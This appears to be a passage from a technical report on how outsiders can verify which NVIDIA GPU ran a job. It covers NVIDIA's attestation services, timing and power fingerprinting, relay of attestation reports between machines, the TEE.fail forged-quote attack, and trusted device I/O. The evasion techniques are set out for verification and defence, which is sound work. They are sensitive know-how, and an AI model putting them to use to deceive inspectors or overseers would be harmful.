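Intel describes its service and NVIDIA's as "two independent verifiers", and Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, call Intel's an independent trust service. This is fair for the CPU, at least for someone who distrusts the cloud provider, because Intel checks the CPU quote itself. For the GPU, the standard method adds no independent check of the evidence. Intel forwards the evidence to NVIDIA, checks the certificate on NVIDIA's answer and copies the claims into its own signed result. In the sample, the `iss` claim,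 which names the issuer, still gives the address of NVIDIA's service. If that service is unavailable, Intel issues no result at all.

Intel's optional local verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values itself, so it doesn't depend on NVIDIA's verdict or on NVIDIA's service being up at the time. The reference values and the revocation status still come from NVIDIA. Other software follows the standard method of having NVIDIA's service evaluate the GPU. NVIDIA documents a setup in which Trustee, an open-source program that releases secrets to verified machines, does this. The announcement *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* introduces a library from outside NVIDIA that does the same.

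So an outsider can do the comparison, but the facts it uses still come from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA certified a key that existed only in a file, whoever held that key could sign reports for an imaginary GPU, and every method in the table would accept them. If NVIDIA published reference values for altered firmware, `measres` would still be "success" for a GPU running it. Outsiders can inspect the verifier code NVIDIA has released, but most of the code that runs on the GPU and writes the report remains closed.

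How much this weakens the signed report depends on who is relying on it. In a dispute between a tenant and a cloud provider, NVIDIA gains little by lying for one side, and a false certificate would endanger the reputation of every other GPU it sells. An export authority has more reason for doubt, because NVIDIA sold the chips under investigation. The auditor's list also helps here. If inspectors record the identity certificate of every GPU when it arrives, a certificate that NVIDIA creates later for a nonexistent chip will not be on the list. The list would not reveal altered firmware that NVIDIA had approved.

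NVIDIA also learns about the GPUs checked through its remote service. Under the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to the service, the company collects internet addresses and each GPU's identity and certificates, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. A company checking its own servers may not mind, but an inspectorate might not want a foreign manufacturer to know which GPUs it was examining and when. Running its own verifier would reduce what NVIDIA learns, but NVIDIA could still see which device was of interest whenever the verifier checked the status of that device's certificate with NVIDIA.

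### Which GPUs and modes can produce a report

NVIDIA's remote service opened in July 2023, supporting only the H100, and added the Blackwell generation in January 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a report in confidential computing mode requires a confidential virtual machine, an H100 or later GPU that supports the mode, and a suitable driver. By August 2025 the supported products were the Hopper H100, H200, H800 and H20, and the Blackwell B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. NVIDIA has since added the HGX B300, a server platform with Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

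Large models need several GPUs at once, and support for this came later. In August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU in the standard mode. The exception was Protected PCIe, a mode for Hopper servers that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now also lists the B200 for multi-GPU use, and NVIDIA writes that the B200 and B300 platforms encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs.

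NVIDIA's guidance for confidential containers does not cover providers who rent out fractions of a GPU. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* rules out both ways of sharing a card, by dividing the chip into separate partitions or by giving several virtual machines a virtual GPU each. It also requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential computing mode. A separate devtools mode resembles that mode but switches protections off so that programmers can measure performance, and GPUs in devtools mode fail attestation.

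The full mode reduces throughput. NVIDIA tested it on an HGX B300 server with a 397-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5 and measured a drop of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. A provider with thousands of GPUs might not accept that loss for jobs whose customers have not asked for protection.

Blackwell GPUs can also sign reports outside confidential computing mode, so no confidential virtual machine is necessary. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, this software library collects evidence directly from the GPU's firmware, and NVIDIA designed and tested it for Blackwell. This would let an auditor check the identity and firmware of ordinary servers across a fleet, as Fleet Intelligence does.

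An ordinary server leaves more room for interference after the GPU signs its report than one in confidential computing mode. Gu and colleagues measured the difference on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million positions in the main window through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a nonzero value. In confidential computing mode, a firewall hid nearly everything, and only 1,042 positions (about 0.02%) returned one. NVIDIA has not documented what all of those positions do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. They write that in ordinary mode the host's administrators can freely read and change the registers and the GPU's memory. Reports from both modes can identify U equally well, but in ordinary mode no firewall would stop an operator from altering job J's data in U's memory a second after the report.

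A reader should therefore know which kind of report a result is based on, but version 3.0 has no claim for the mode. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose one, called `ear_nvidia_purpose`, in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. The claim distinguishes reports that a GPU makes for infrastructure checks from those it makes in a confidential computing mode, so that nobody can pass off one kind as the other. The draft is still a work in progress and covers GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

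The system does not cover older NVIDIA GPUs. The reply in a late-2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, describes the version for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, as more of a proof of concept. If J ran on an A100, an Ampere GPU still in wide use, the provider could not offer a signed report of this kind.

Other makers' accelerators would need their own keys, certificates and reference values, because everything in NVIDIA's chain traces back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's documents often mention AMD as a maker of CPUs. AMD's SEV-SNP technology attests a confidential virtual machine and does not show whether an AMD GPU is genuine. If J ran partly on AMD GPUs or Google's TPUs, an NVIDIA verifier could not check that part. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for two other types of AI chip, intelligence processing units and neural processing units.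 The researchers behind those designs generally had more freedom to change the hardware than researchers working with finished NVIDIA GPUs. The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA is meant to provide a common format that could eventually cover other accelerators, but so far it defines GPU claims only for NVIDIA's.

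## The case for timing and power measurements

An A100 cannot produce a signed report for an outsider, and an NVIDIA verifier cannot check an AMD chip. But every chip takes time and draws current when it computes, and an outsider can measure the time with a clock and the current with a probe, without a key from the maker. The argument for relying on these measurements is that a chip's physical behaviour is hard to imitate. A modified driver can return U's serial number from any card, but it cannot make a slow chip finish early or train a model without electricity. The outsider also does not have to trust NVIDIA to certify only genuine keys, or assume that nobody has extracted the identity key from U's fuses.

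Timing and power measurements can identify a model of chip, an individual chip or a kind of work. Researchers call all of these "fingerprints", but a method that distinguishes an H200 from a B200 may not be able to tell two H200s apart, and neither result shows whether the chip is training a model.

### A checksum with a deadline

Timing checks began with CPUs and small sensors. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) brought them to NVIDIA's A100 in *SAGE*. In their system, a trusted program on the server's CPU sends the GPU a small routine and a random challenge. The routine computes a checksum of its own code, a short number that changes if the code changes. The challenge determines the order in which the routine reads the code, so nobody can compute the checksum in advance.

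An intruder who alters the routine must also make it catch every read of a changed part and substitute the original value, or the checksum will be wrong. This takes extra instructions, and the routine leaves no time for them because it already occupies all 108 of the A100's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of arithmetic units that do the chip's work. The researchers wrote the routine's main loop directly in machine code because NVIDIA's own tools produced much slower code. The CPU program accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline.

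In their tests, the routine took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimate that an honest run would miss it about 0.5% of the time. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop, the shortest time they report was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds past the deadline.

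That test used a simplified routine. The full design also rewrites one of its own instructions on every pass, so that an intruder cannot run altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The A100 is slow to load rewritten instructions, so this version reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which makes an inserted instruction harder to detect. Another variant recovered the lost speed, but the CPU took 8 minutes to verify it on one test machine and 39 minutes on another. Ivanov and colleagues think a GPU maker could do better because it has full knowledge of the hardware.

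Several of SAGE's assumptions fail for job J. The verifier has to run on the same machine as the GPU, inside an enclave (a protected area of an Intel CPU), so the outsider relies on a key in the CPU instead of one in the GPU. The verifier also has to know the exact GPU model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, and trust the GPU's firmware. SAGE assumes a remote attacker who can change only software, but a provider who owns the machine could install a faster card and use the time saved. Even a genuine result would show only that an A100 of the right specification had computed the checksum, and any other A100 of that specification could stand in for U.

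SAGE links a program to a GPU. After a successful check, the GPU routine and the CPU program agree on a secret key, and the routine verifies a hash of the customer's program before launching it. The link lasts for one run, so the next program needs a new check.

### Telling models apart

A tenant can look for a substituted card without an enclave or special access. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) consider a tenant who can run ordinary programs on a rented GPU but cannot read its firmware, serial number or an attestation report. The tenant's program makes one streaming multiprocessor (SM) at a time read repeatedly from a region of memory and counts the clock cycles each read takes. An SM close to that region gets its data sooner than a distant one. The measurements form a table of delays, with a row for each SM and a column for each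 memory region.

The program condenses the table into a summary. It then hashes the summary together with the program's code, its settings and some network measurements to make a small "topology certificate". Someone without a GPU can check the hashes and recompute the conclusions from the summary.

The pattern of delays reflects how the maker laid out the chip:

| GPU | SMs | Pattern | Extra delay between halves |
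|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One memory domain | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two halves of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two halves of 74 | 30 cycles |

A B200 is made of two pieces of silicon joined together. On average, its SMs needed 278 cycles to read from memory on their own half and 308 to read from the other half. The 30-cycle difference, or 15.5 nanoseconds, is more than 300 times the random variation that Alpay and Alpay measured in a long run on another GPU. *DGNA* (2026) independently found two-part memory in the A100 and H100, with gaps of 161 and 174 cycles. Those gaps come from a different kind of read, so a verifier would have to compare results from the same test program.

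A tenant who paid for a B200 and received a V100 would find out this way. But the table is based on one rented GPU of each model and gives no error rate. It also does not show whether the method can distinguish similar models such as the H100 and H20, which share a chip design and which a signed report does not distinguish.

### Telling individual chips apart

To identify U itself, the pattern must stay constant on one chip and differ between two chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) provided early evidence for the second condition. Using only a script in a web page, it distinguished computers with identical hardware and software by small speed differences among each GPU's execution units.

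Alpay and Alpay tested the first condition by running an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measuring it about once a minute. The delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 cycles, and every snapshot correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher. They did not test the second condition. Their program distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with 170 and 188 SMs. For chips of the same model, they cite earlier work.

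Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, compared two GPUs of the same model. The two L40s had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns of delay across their SMs had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. The likely causes are small manufacturing variations and the choice of which SMs to disable, since each L40 uses 142 of the 144 on the chip. The average delay of each SM stayed the same after an hour of heavy use, but finer details shifted. A model trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time under load, compared with 91.4% for one calibrated under load.

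Two chips are too few to estimate how often a third would resemble one of them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on a single model, using 24 rented H200s. Its program makes the SMs add one to a shared counter at the same time and records the order in which they arrive. Over 480 runs, a single new measurement matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two measurements raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval lower bound: 98.5%).

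Tee and Happel's design also addresses replay. A provider who has measured U's latencies once could present the same table after moving U elsewhere. In their scheme, a random seed changes the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on each chip. Before a chip is sold, the inspectors record its fingerprints for many seeds, and they later use each seed only once. The seed serves as a nonce, though the inspectors can use only seeds they have already tried on that chip.

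The published test always picked the closest of 24 registered chips, so it does not show how often an unregistered chip would pass as U. If the single-measurement error stayed at 1.2%, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify about 1,200, and the error would probably grow with so many candidates. Tee and Happel list open questions about temperature, transport and ageing, and about whether an adversary could compute U's answer without U. A signature from U's fused key avoids the problems of temperature, transport and ageing because it either verifies or doesn't.

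### Using delay to check the location

The network measurements in a topology certificate give a rough location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply takes ρ seconds to come back, the machine that sent it is at most

`r = ½ × ρ × 200,000 km/s`

away. For the B200, the quickest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of that measuring point. Alpay and Alpay used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, and discarded one whose registered position was physically impossible. The others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

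An earlier test with fewer and more distant measuring points was much less precise. It ruled out nine of eleven candidate sites, leaving Reykjavik and the claimed site, Sofia. A slow reply does not show that a machine is far away, because a provider can delay replies.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a computer in the permitted place from answering for a GPU somewhere else, because that computer could not reproduce the GPU's pattern of delays. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the probes timed a connection to an open port on the server, and the GPU was measured in a separate step that took about 2.5 seconds on the B200. Hashing both results into one certificate shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that they came from the same place. Tee and Happel propose to include the fingerprint calculation in the timed reply, which would solve this problem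 if the calculation always took the same time. Their calculation takes about 2.9 seconds, and each millisecond of uncertainty in that time adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

### Testing whether a GPU is busy

A chip's model and identity don't show whether it was working. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the outsider sends the GPU small tasks and times the answers. The answers should take longer if the GPU is busy with something else. The study tested four tasks while language models ran on the same GPU.

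| Task | What the GPU has to do | Effect of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | On a T4, a larger model caused a longer delay |
| Delay function | Carry out a long calculation whose steps cannot run in parallel | On a T4, answers slowed when the model competed for the general arithmetic units |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices of 32,768 rows and columns on the tensor cores | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
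| Memory residency | Hash a 60-gigabyte block of random data that must stay in GPU memory | On an H100, a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block out and delayed the answer |

The timing of the proof of work varies widely by chance, so the outsider needs many answers to see a trend. The delay function's timing is steadier. The proof of work, the delay function and the matrix task all slow down the customer's work and use extra power when they run continuously. The memory test uses little power and can run at random moments, about once a minute on average in the study. It also gave the clearest signal, because answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's ordinary memory.

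This last test works best for showing that a GPU is free. Suppose J's model fills 70 gigabytes and U has 80. The model and the 60-gigabyte block cannot both fit in U's memory, so a correct, quick answer at 04:00 would be strong evidence that J was not on U. A slow answer would be consistent with J, but also with any other large job or with a provider who waited before replying. These tests could therefore help a provider support a claim that U was idle, but would do little to prove that it was busy.

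Monfared and colleagues show that the timings are distinguishable under different loads, but they do not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would be wrong. They also suggest checking the type of chip by using tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. These differences are the same for every chip of a given model, so they identify only the model.

### Measuring the current

A GPU's sensors can reveal the kind of work it is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, using readings such as power, temperature and memory use. But the result holds only if the hardware prevents the operator from changing those readings.

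An outsider can avoid this problem by clamping a probe around the GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did so on one H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. To disguise a workload from the probe, an operator has to change the work itself. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

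A classifier of this sort has to learn from examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a method in which the verifier records only the work that the operator has declared, and a program flags any current that looks different. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200, again with a probe on the supply cable, and divided it into five-second windows. The program learned only from inference and idle time, yet flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training.

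Kimpson then ran the program continuously over a day of recordings it had not learned from. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The program detected all 188 time-shared episodes of training, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Inference ran for less than half an hour without an alarm, which is too short a test to statistically rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour. A data centre with thousands of GPUs could not investigate alarms at anything close to that rate.

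The method also depends on the quality of the first recordings. When they left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, so the verifier would notice the mistake. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the program can learn to treat it as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm works. The recordings also have to cover more than one session, because with only one, the program flagged 29% of the declared inference from other days.

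An alarm means only that the current did not match the declared work. The program also flagged test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, and a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson used one GPU and one small model of 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises was adapted to the detector. The probe did not measure the current that the card draws through its slot. For J, such a probe could check whether U's current from 02:00 to 06:00 resembled the declared inference, but the study used only one model, so there is no evidence that the probe could distinguish J's model from one that needs less compute.

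### How much work a power reading can account for

A power meter can confirm the total energy without the provider's software. If U averaged 600 watts for four hours, an independent meter on its supply should show the same 8.64 million joules as U's own counter. Converting joules into computation is much harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the energy as

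`E = r × C + E₀`

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, r the average energy per operation and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter gives only E. The operator influences r, which depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies. To take round numbers and ignore E₀, U's 8.64 million joules would pay for 8.64 × 10¹⁸ operations at one trillionth of a joule each, but only half as many at two.

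One analysis uses measurements on A100s to calculate how much undeclared work a power record could fail to exclude, as a share of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. In the worst case the share is 1.16, so the record excludes almost nothing. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide a share of at least 0.41. With all the analysis's restrictions applied, including a verifier who can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the share falls to 0.059. All these figures assume that the declared work ran, which the meter cannot confirm.

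A power meter farther from the chip reveals less about individual GPUs but may still detect large training runs, in which thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm. In simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the program. The program would not help with J, which is inference on a single GPU.

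### Applying the measurements to job J

The table compares the methods on the six claims about J. "Fingerprint" covers the latency patterns and the race between SMs.

| Claim | SAGE | Fingerprint | Timed tasks | Current probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is the stated model | Assumed | Yes, if the layouts differ enough | Partly, from rounding differences | No |
| The chip is U | No | Yes, in tests of up to 24 chips | No | Only if an inspector saw U on that cable |
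| U had the expected firmware | Assumed | No | No | No |
| The job's machine was using U | Only that it was using some suitable GPU | Only if the job's own machine runs the test | No | Only that the card on the cable was active |
| The job was J | Yes, at launch | No | No | Only the kind of work |
| This held for four hours | For one run | Only during tests | Only during tests | Yes, while the probe is in place |

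The maker's signed report has its clearest advantage in the firmware row, because firmware that copied J's prompts to the provider might not change U's timing or current enough for anyone to notice. But the current probe is the only method here that covers the whole period from 02:00 to 06:00, including 02:10, when the provider might move the job.

Combining the two kinds of physical measurement could also tie an answer to a particular card. An inspector with a probe on U's cable could send a fingerprint challenge at a random moment and check that U's current rose while the answer was being prepared. None of these studies tried this, and it would require equipment inside the server, which a tenant or a foreign inspectorate may not be able to arrange.

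## Whether the reported GPU is the one doing the work

A valid attestation report from a GPU does not show which GPU ran a given job. A provider can keep the attested GPU in one server and run the job in another, and the report's signature will still be valid.

### How a fresh answer can come from another machine

Suppose the provider has two servers. Machine A runs J on V, a GPU that the outsider would not accept. Machine B has U, which is idle. At 02:00 the outsider sends a nonce to A. Software on A forwards it to B, U signs it, and A returns U's report as its own. The outsider then makes the usual checks.

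| What the outsider checks | Result | Machine it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Valid | B |
| Nonce | Matches | B |
| Firmware measurements | Match | B |
| `ueid`, against the list of known chips | U | B |
| Which GPU ran J | No evidence | A |

Relay means passing a challenge to a different, genuine device. The matching nonce shows that the answer is fresh, but U will sign any nonce it receives, and the nonce contains nothing tied to the machine that requested the signature. Even if the outsider sent a new nonce every ten minutes, A could forward each one to U.

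Timing the answer would not help much either. If A and B are a kilometre apart, the detour adds about 10 microseconds, far less than the ordinary variation in internet delay.

CPU attestation has the same problem. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post by the confidential computing company Anjuna, describes an analysis led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of systems that produce CPU evidence while setting up a TLS connection, the kind that protects web traffic. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay, in which the client receives genuine evidence from one machine but encrypts its data to another.

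### From the report to the job

Confidential computing deals with relay by bringing in the CPU. The CPU signs a report on the confidential virtual machine, called a CPU quote, and the software inside that machine deals with the GPU. The argument that the reported GPU did the work then has five premises:

1. The CPU quote shows which software started in the guest.
2. That software includes an honest GPU driver.
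3. The driver opened an SPDM session with a GPU. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a standard for encrypted, authenticated channels between a computer and its devices.
4. The attestation report comes from the GPU at the other end of that session.
5. The guest sent J over that session.

Premise 1 depends on the CPU maker's hardware and keys. On a server with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the CPU hashes the guest's initial contents, and separate registers record later stages of start-up. The guest can also add 64 bytes of its own, such as a nonce or the hash of a key, to the signed report, called a quote. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's study of TDX and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, recomputed some expected hashes from a public Ubuntu image and matched them to a live quote. An outsider who doesn't know the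 expected hashes learns little from the quote. This is a particular problem when an AI company builds its own guest and reports to a government, because the government first has to learn what that guest contains. If the quote is false, the outsider can only trust the provider about everything that follows.

As CENSUS points out, the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the card but not the driver itself, and a compromised driver could tamper with the session's set-up. Like machine A, it could run J on V and forward the nonce to B. The evidence for premise 2 therefore has to come from CPU-side measurements of what the guest loads.

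The session in premise 3 is well documented for the H100. The kernel module and the GPU's system processor (GSP) negotiate a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 derived keys: six for traffic with GSP, six for traffic with the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. The hypervisor carries the encrypted traffic but does not have the keys.

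A GPU outside confidential computing mode has no such protected channel to the guest. Blackwell GPUs can still sign reports in that state, but without the channel, premises 3 to 5 of the argument are unsupported. An auditor who collects these reports from a fleet learns which chips signed them, but has to use scheduler records or physical measurements to find out which ones ran the workload.

### Whether the session and the report concern the same GPU

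NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel module, so part of premise 4 can be checked. *SPDM Object Module*, a file from a 2024 version, contains the code that opens the session. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates, and the SPDM library calls a function to check that they lead back to a trusted root. NVIDIA has replaced that function with a stub that always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, checking the chain is the verifier's responsibility, and the stub avoids compatibility problems. The driver also does not request a summary of the GPU's measurements during the key exchange.

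When the session opens, the driver code has not yet established that the device at the other end is a genuine NVIDIA GPU. A verifier can check that later, if somebody runs one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a stricter order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, but the paper measures speed and takes the security design as given. In both the driver code and Gu and colleagues' observations, key negotiation comes before attestation. The switch to the ready state waits for attestation, but users can make that switch by hand.

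The driver, or a verifier in the guest, could still link the session to the report by later checking that the same device certificate is behind both. The file contains no such check, but it does keep a copy of a certificate chain, and it calls routines for particular GPU models in other files, where the check could be. Gu and colleagues do not mention one in their step-by-step account of attestation, and NVIDIA's list of claims has no entry for it. The public record therefore does not establish that the driver makes this check.

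The check would matter even with an honest driver. A hypervisor decides which device the guest receives, so it could present an imitation GPU that opens the session with a certificate the provider made. If the imitation then forwarded the request for a report to U in machine B, the report would verify, but comparing its certificate with the one that opened the session would expose the difference.

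A separate comparison may be unnecessary if the driver requests the report over the connection it has already authenticated, or if it gives the verifier the same certificates it used to open the session. The imitation would also have to behave enough like a GPU to satisfy the driver. Gu and colleagues report several weaknesses in the traffic between guest and GPU, but not this one. NVIDIA could resolve the question by documenting the check, or by having the GPU include a hash of the session in the data it signs.

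### Whether the job used the session

The evidence that work travels over the session is good but incomplete. Gu and colleagues saw the user-level part of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, collect two sets of session-derived keys from the kernel module. CUDA's own code is closed, so they call their account of how it uses those keys to launch work "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 GPU to the guest and recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption routine, which handled 8.44 gibibytes in total, so at least the bulk data crossed in encrypted form.

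Some of the data used to keep track of commands stays unencrypted. Gu and colleagues found that the host could read and change the markers that determine which command comes next, so it might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands to GSP. That could disrupt J, but it would not move J to V, because V does not have the keys.

Even with an honest driver, the guest may not use the GPU at all. A guest normally has a network connection, so its program could send every prompt to another server and return the answers while U sits idle. The CPU quote and U's report would still be genuine, and the session would still be open. Ruling this out requires knowing what program the guest is running.

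### A borrowed report that passed

In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that researchers had obtained the keys Intel CPUs use for attestation by attaching equipment to a server's memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in a 2026 poster, *TEE.fail*, that once they could forge the CPU quote, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

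In tests on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX guests, two applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection. One was a tool for hosting programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model.

This attack carried out the case of machines A and B on real software. It did not need the GPU's key, and the borrowed report was genuine. Because premise 1 was false, the outsider had no reason to believe that the driver was honest or that a session existed, and the GPU's report did not provide one.

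Including a hash of the session in the report would not have stopped this kind of forger, who could open a real session with the distant GPU from unprotected software, obtain a correct report of that session, and run the job somewhere else. Anyone who relies on a GPU report as proof of use therefore relies on the CPU maker's keys as much as on NVIDIA's. If a tenant's provider cannot forge quotes, the tenant's argument still holds, except for the gaps in premises 4 and 5.

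### Combining the CPU's evidence with the GPU's

In composite attestation, the client sends the CPU quote and the GPU reports in one request, and Intel returns one signed result. But Intel's documentation describes the two kinds of evidence as independent and allows the GPU to be "local or remote", as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. In Intel's sample result, the CPU section describes a guest and the GPU section describes two Blackwell GPUs, but no claim in either section refers to the other. Intel's signature shows that both sets of evidence passed through one request, but the link between them comes from the client software that gathered them. The outsider can trust that software only if it is part of the measured guest.

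In the same sample, the overall GPU result is true, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. A reader should look at both sections, because the GPU result alone doesn't show that the CPU, on which premise 1 depends, lacked security updates.

CENSUS could not get Intel's composite method to work on Google Cloud in April 2025, so it built its own link between the CPU quote and the GPU's attestation result. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the guest. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the 64 free bytes of the CPU quote. The client checks the quote, then connects again and accepts only that certificate. The program uses this connection to return the GPU's attestation result, and the client uses it to upload the workload.

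The private key stays inside the guest, so a provider who forwarded the first request to another machine could not answer the second connection itself. The same measured program handles both the GPU result and the workload. But it also chooses the nonce for the GPU, so the client has to trust it to use a new one and to query its own GPU. CENSUS's method secures the path from the outsider to the guest but relies on the driver to secure the path from the guest to the GPU.

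In their draft standard for TDX guests with NVIDIA GPUs, Kostal and colleagues say that a party should release secrets only if every component in a composite result is both trusted and bound to the others. The draft includes a claim for this, `ear_all_submods_bound`, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Intel's sample lacks this claim. The claim is optional, and its definition does not state what a verifier must check before setting it to "true", so an outsider would also need to know the verifier's method.

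The draft also requires the set of CPUs and GPUs to stay the same after deployment. Adding a GPU later "must be blocked" because the result describes only the moment when the verifier collected the evidence. Without this rule, a provider could attest a guest with U attached and then attach V. In the case of J, the provider runs the hypervisor that attaches GPUs, so software inside the guest, covered by the CPU quote, would have to block the addition. Kostal and colleagues' text has no formal standing so far. The Internet Engineering Task Force lists it as an individual draft, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

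Two other fields in the draft could help an outsider find the gaps. One gives the public key that verified the GPU's signature, which a program in the guest could compare with the key from the session. The other, `platform_instance_id`, identifies one physical CPU platform, and Intel's sample already includes it. Inspectors who record which GPUs are in each server could list the `ueid` values that belong with each platform ID. If U's report arrived with machine A's platform ID, they would know that somebody had either moved the card or used its report from another machine. This check would fail if the provider had extracted the key from B's CPU, because the provider could then sign quotes in B's name while J ran in A.

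*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to tie the guest to a known data centre by adding a second root of trust that belongs to the infrastructure's owner, such as a security chip in the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only CPUs known to be in physically secure places. Both ideas protect a customer against a stranger who falsely claims to be running in a reputable cloud. They protect less when the data centre's owner is the suspect, because the owner also controls the second root.

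### Trusted device I/O

A newer group of standards moves part of the work from the driver to hardware. The central one is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), in which TEE means trusted execution environment, a general name for protected hardware such as a confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain how it works:

1. The host starts an SPDM exchange between the GPU and a trusted component on the CPU's side.
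2. That component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the guest.
3. The guest decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. The hardware encrypts the PCIe link between CPU and GPU, and the accepted GPU can read and write the guest's private memory directly.

At present the GPU cannot reach that private memory, so the driver and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a staging buffer. Under TDISP, the card that passes the check and the card that receives the data are at the two ends of one authenticated link, which supports premises 3 and 4 much better. An imitation GPU would have to get past the CPU's trusted component and the guest before it received anything. This would not stop someone who can forge the CPU quote, because the outsider still learns about the link from the CPU's side.

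Support for TDISP is arriving slowly. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux first supported link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid used later versions of both the driver and Linux and still found the data going through shared buffers. Kostal and colleagues mention a TDISP mode among the purposes for which a GPU might sign a report. Until an attestation result names that mode, an outsider should not assume that TDISP was in use just because the GPU was a Blackwell.

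### From a snapshot to four hours

A report describes U only at the moment of signing, but J ran for four hours. The session can help cover the rest of that time because it is continuous. Suppose the provider detaches U from the guest at 02:10 and attaches V. V never had the session's keys, so the driver cannot send it encrypted commands without negotiating a new session. An honest driver therefore cannot continue J on V without noticing the change.

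Resets have the same effect. Gu and colleagues describe a reset in which SEC2 deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the server. If the provider resets U and gives it to another customer, J's data are gone and the old session cannot resume. The driver's code also provides for a heartbeat, a regular signal that the session is still active.

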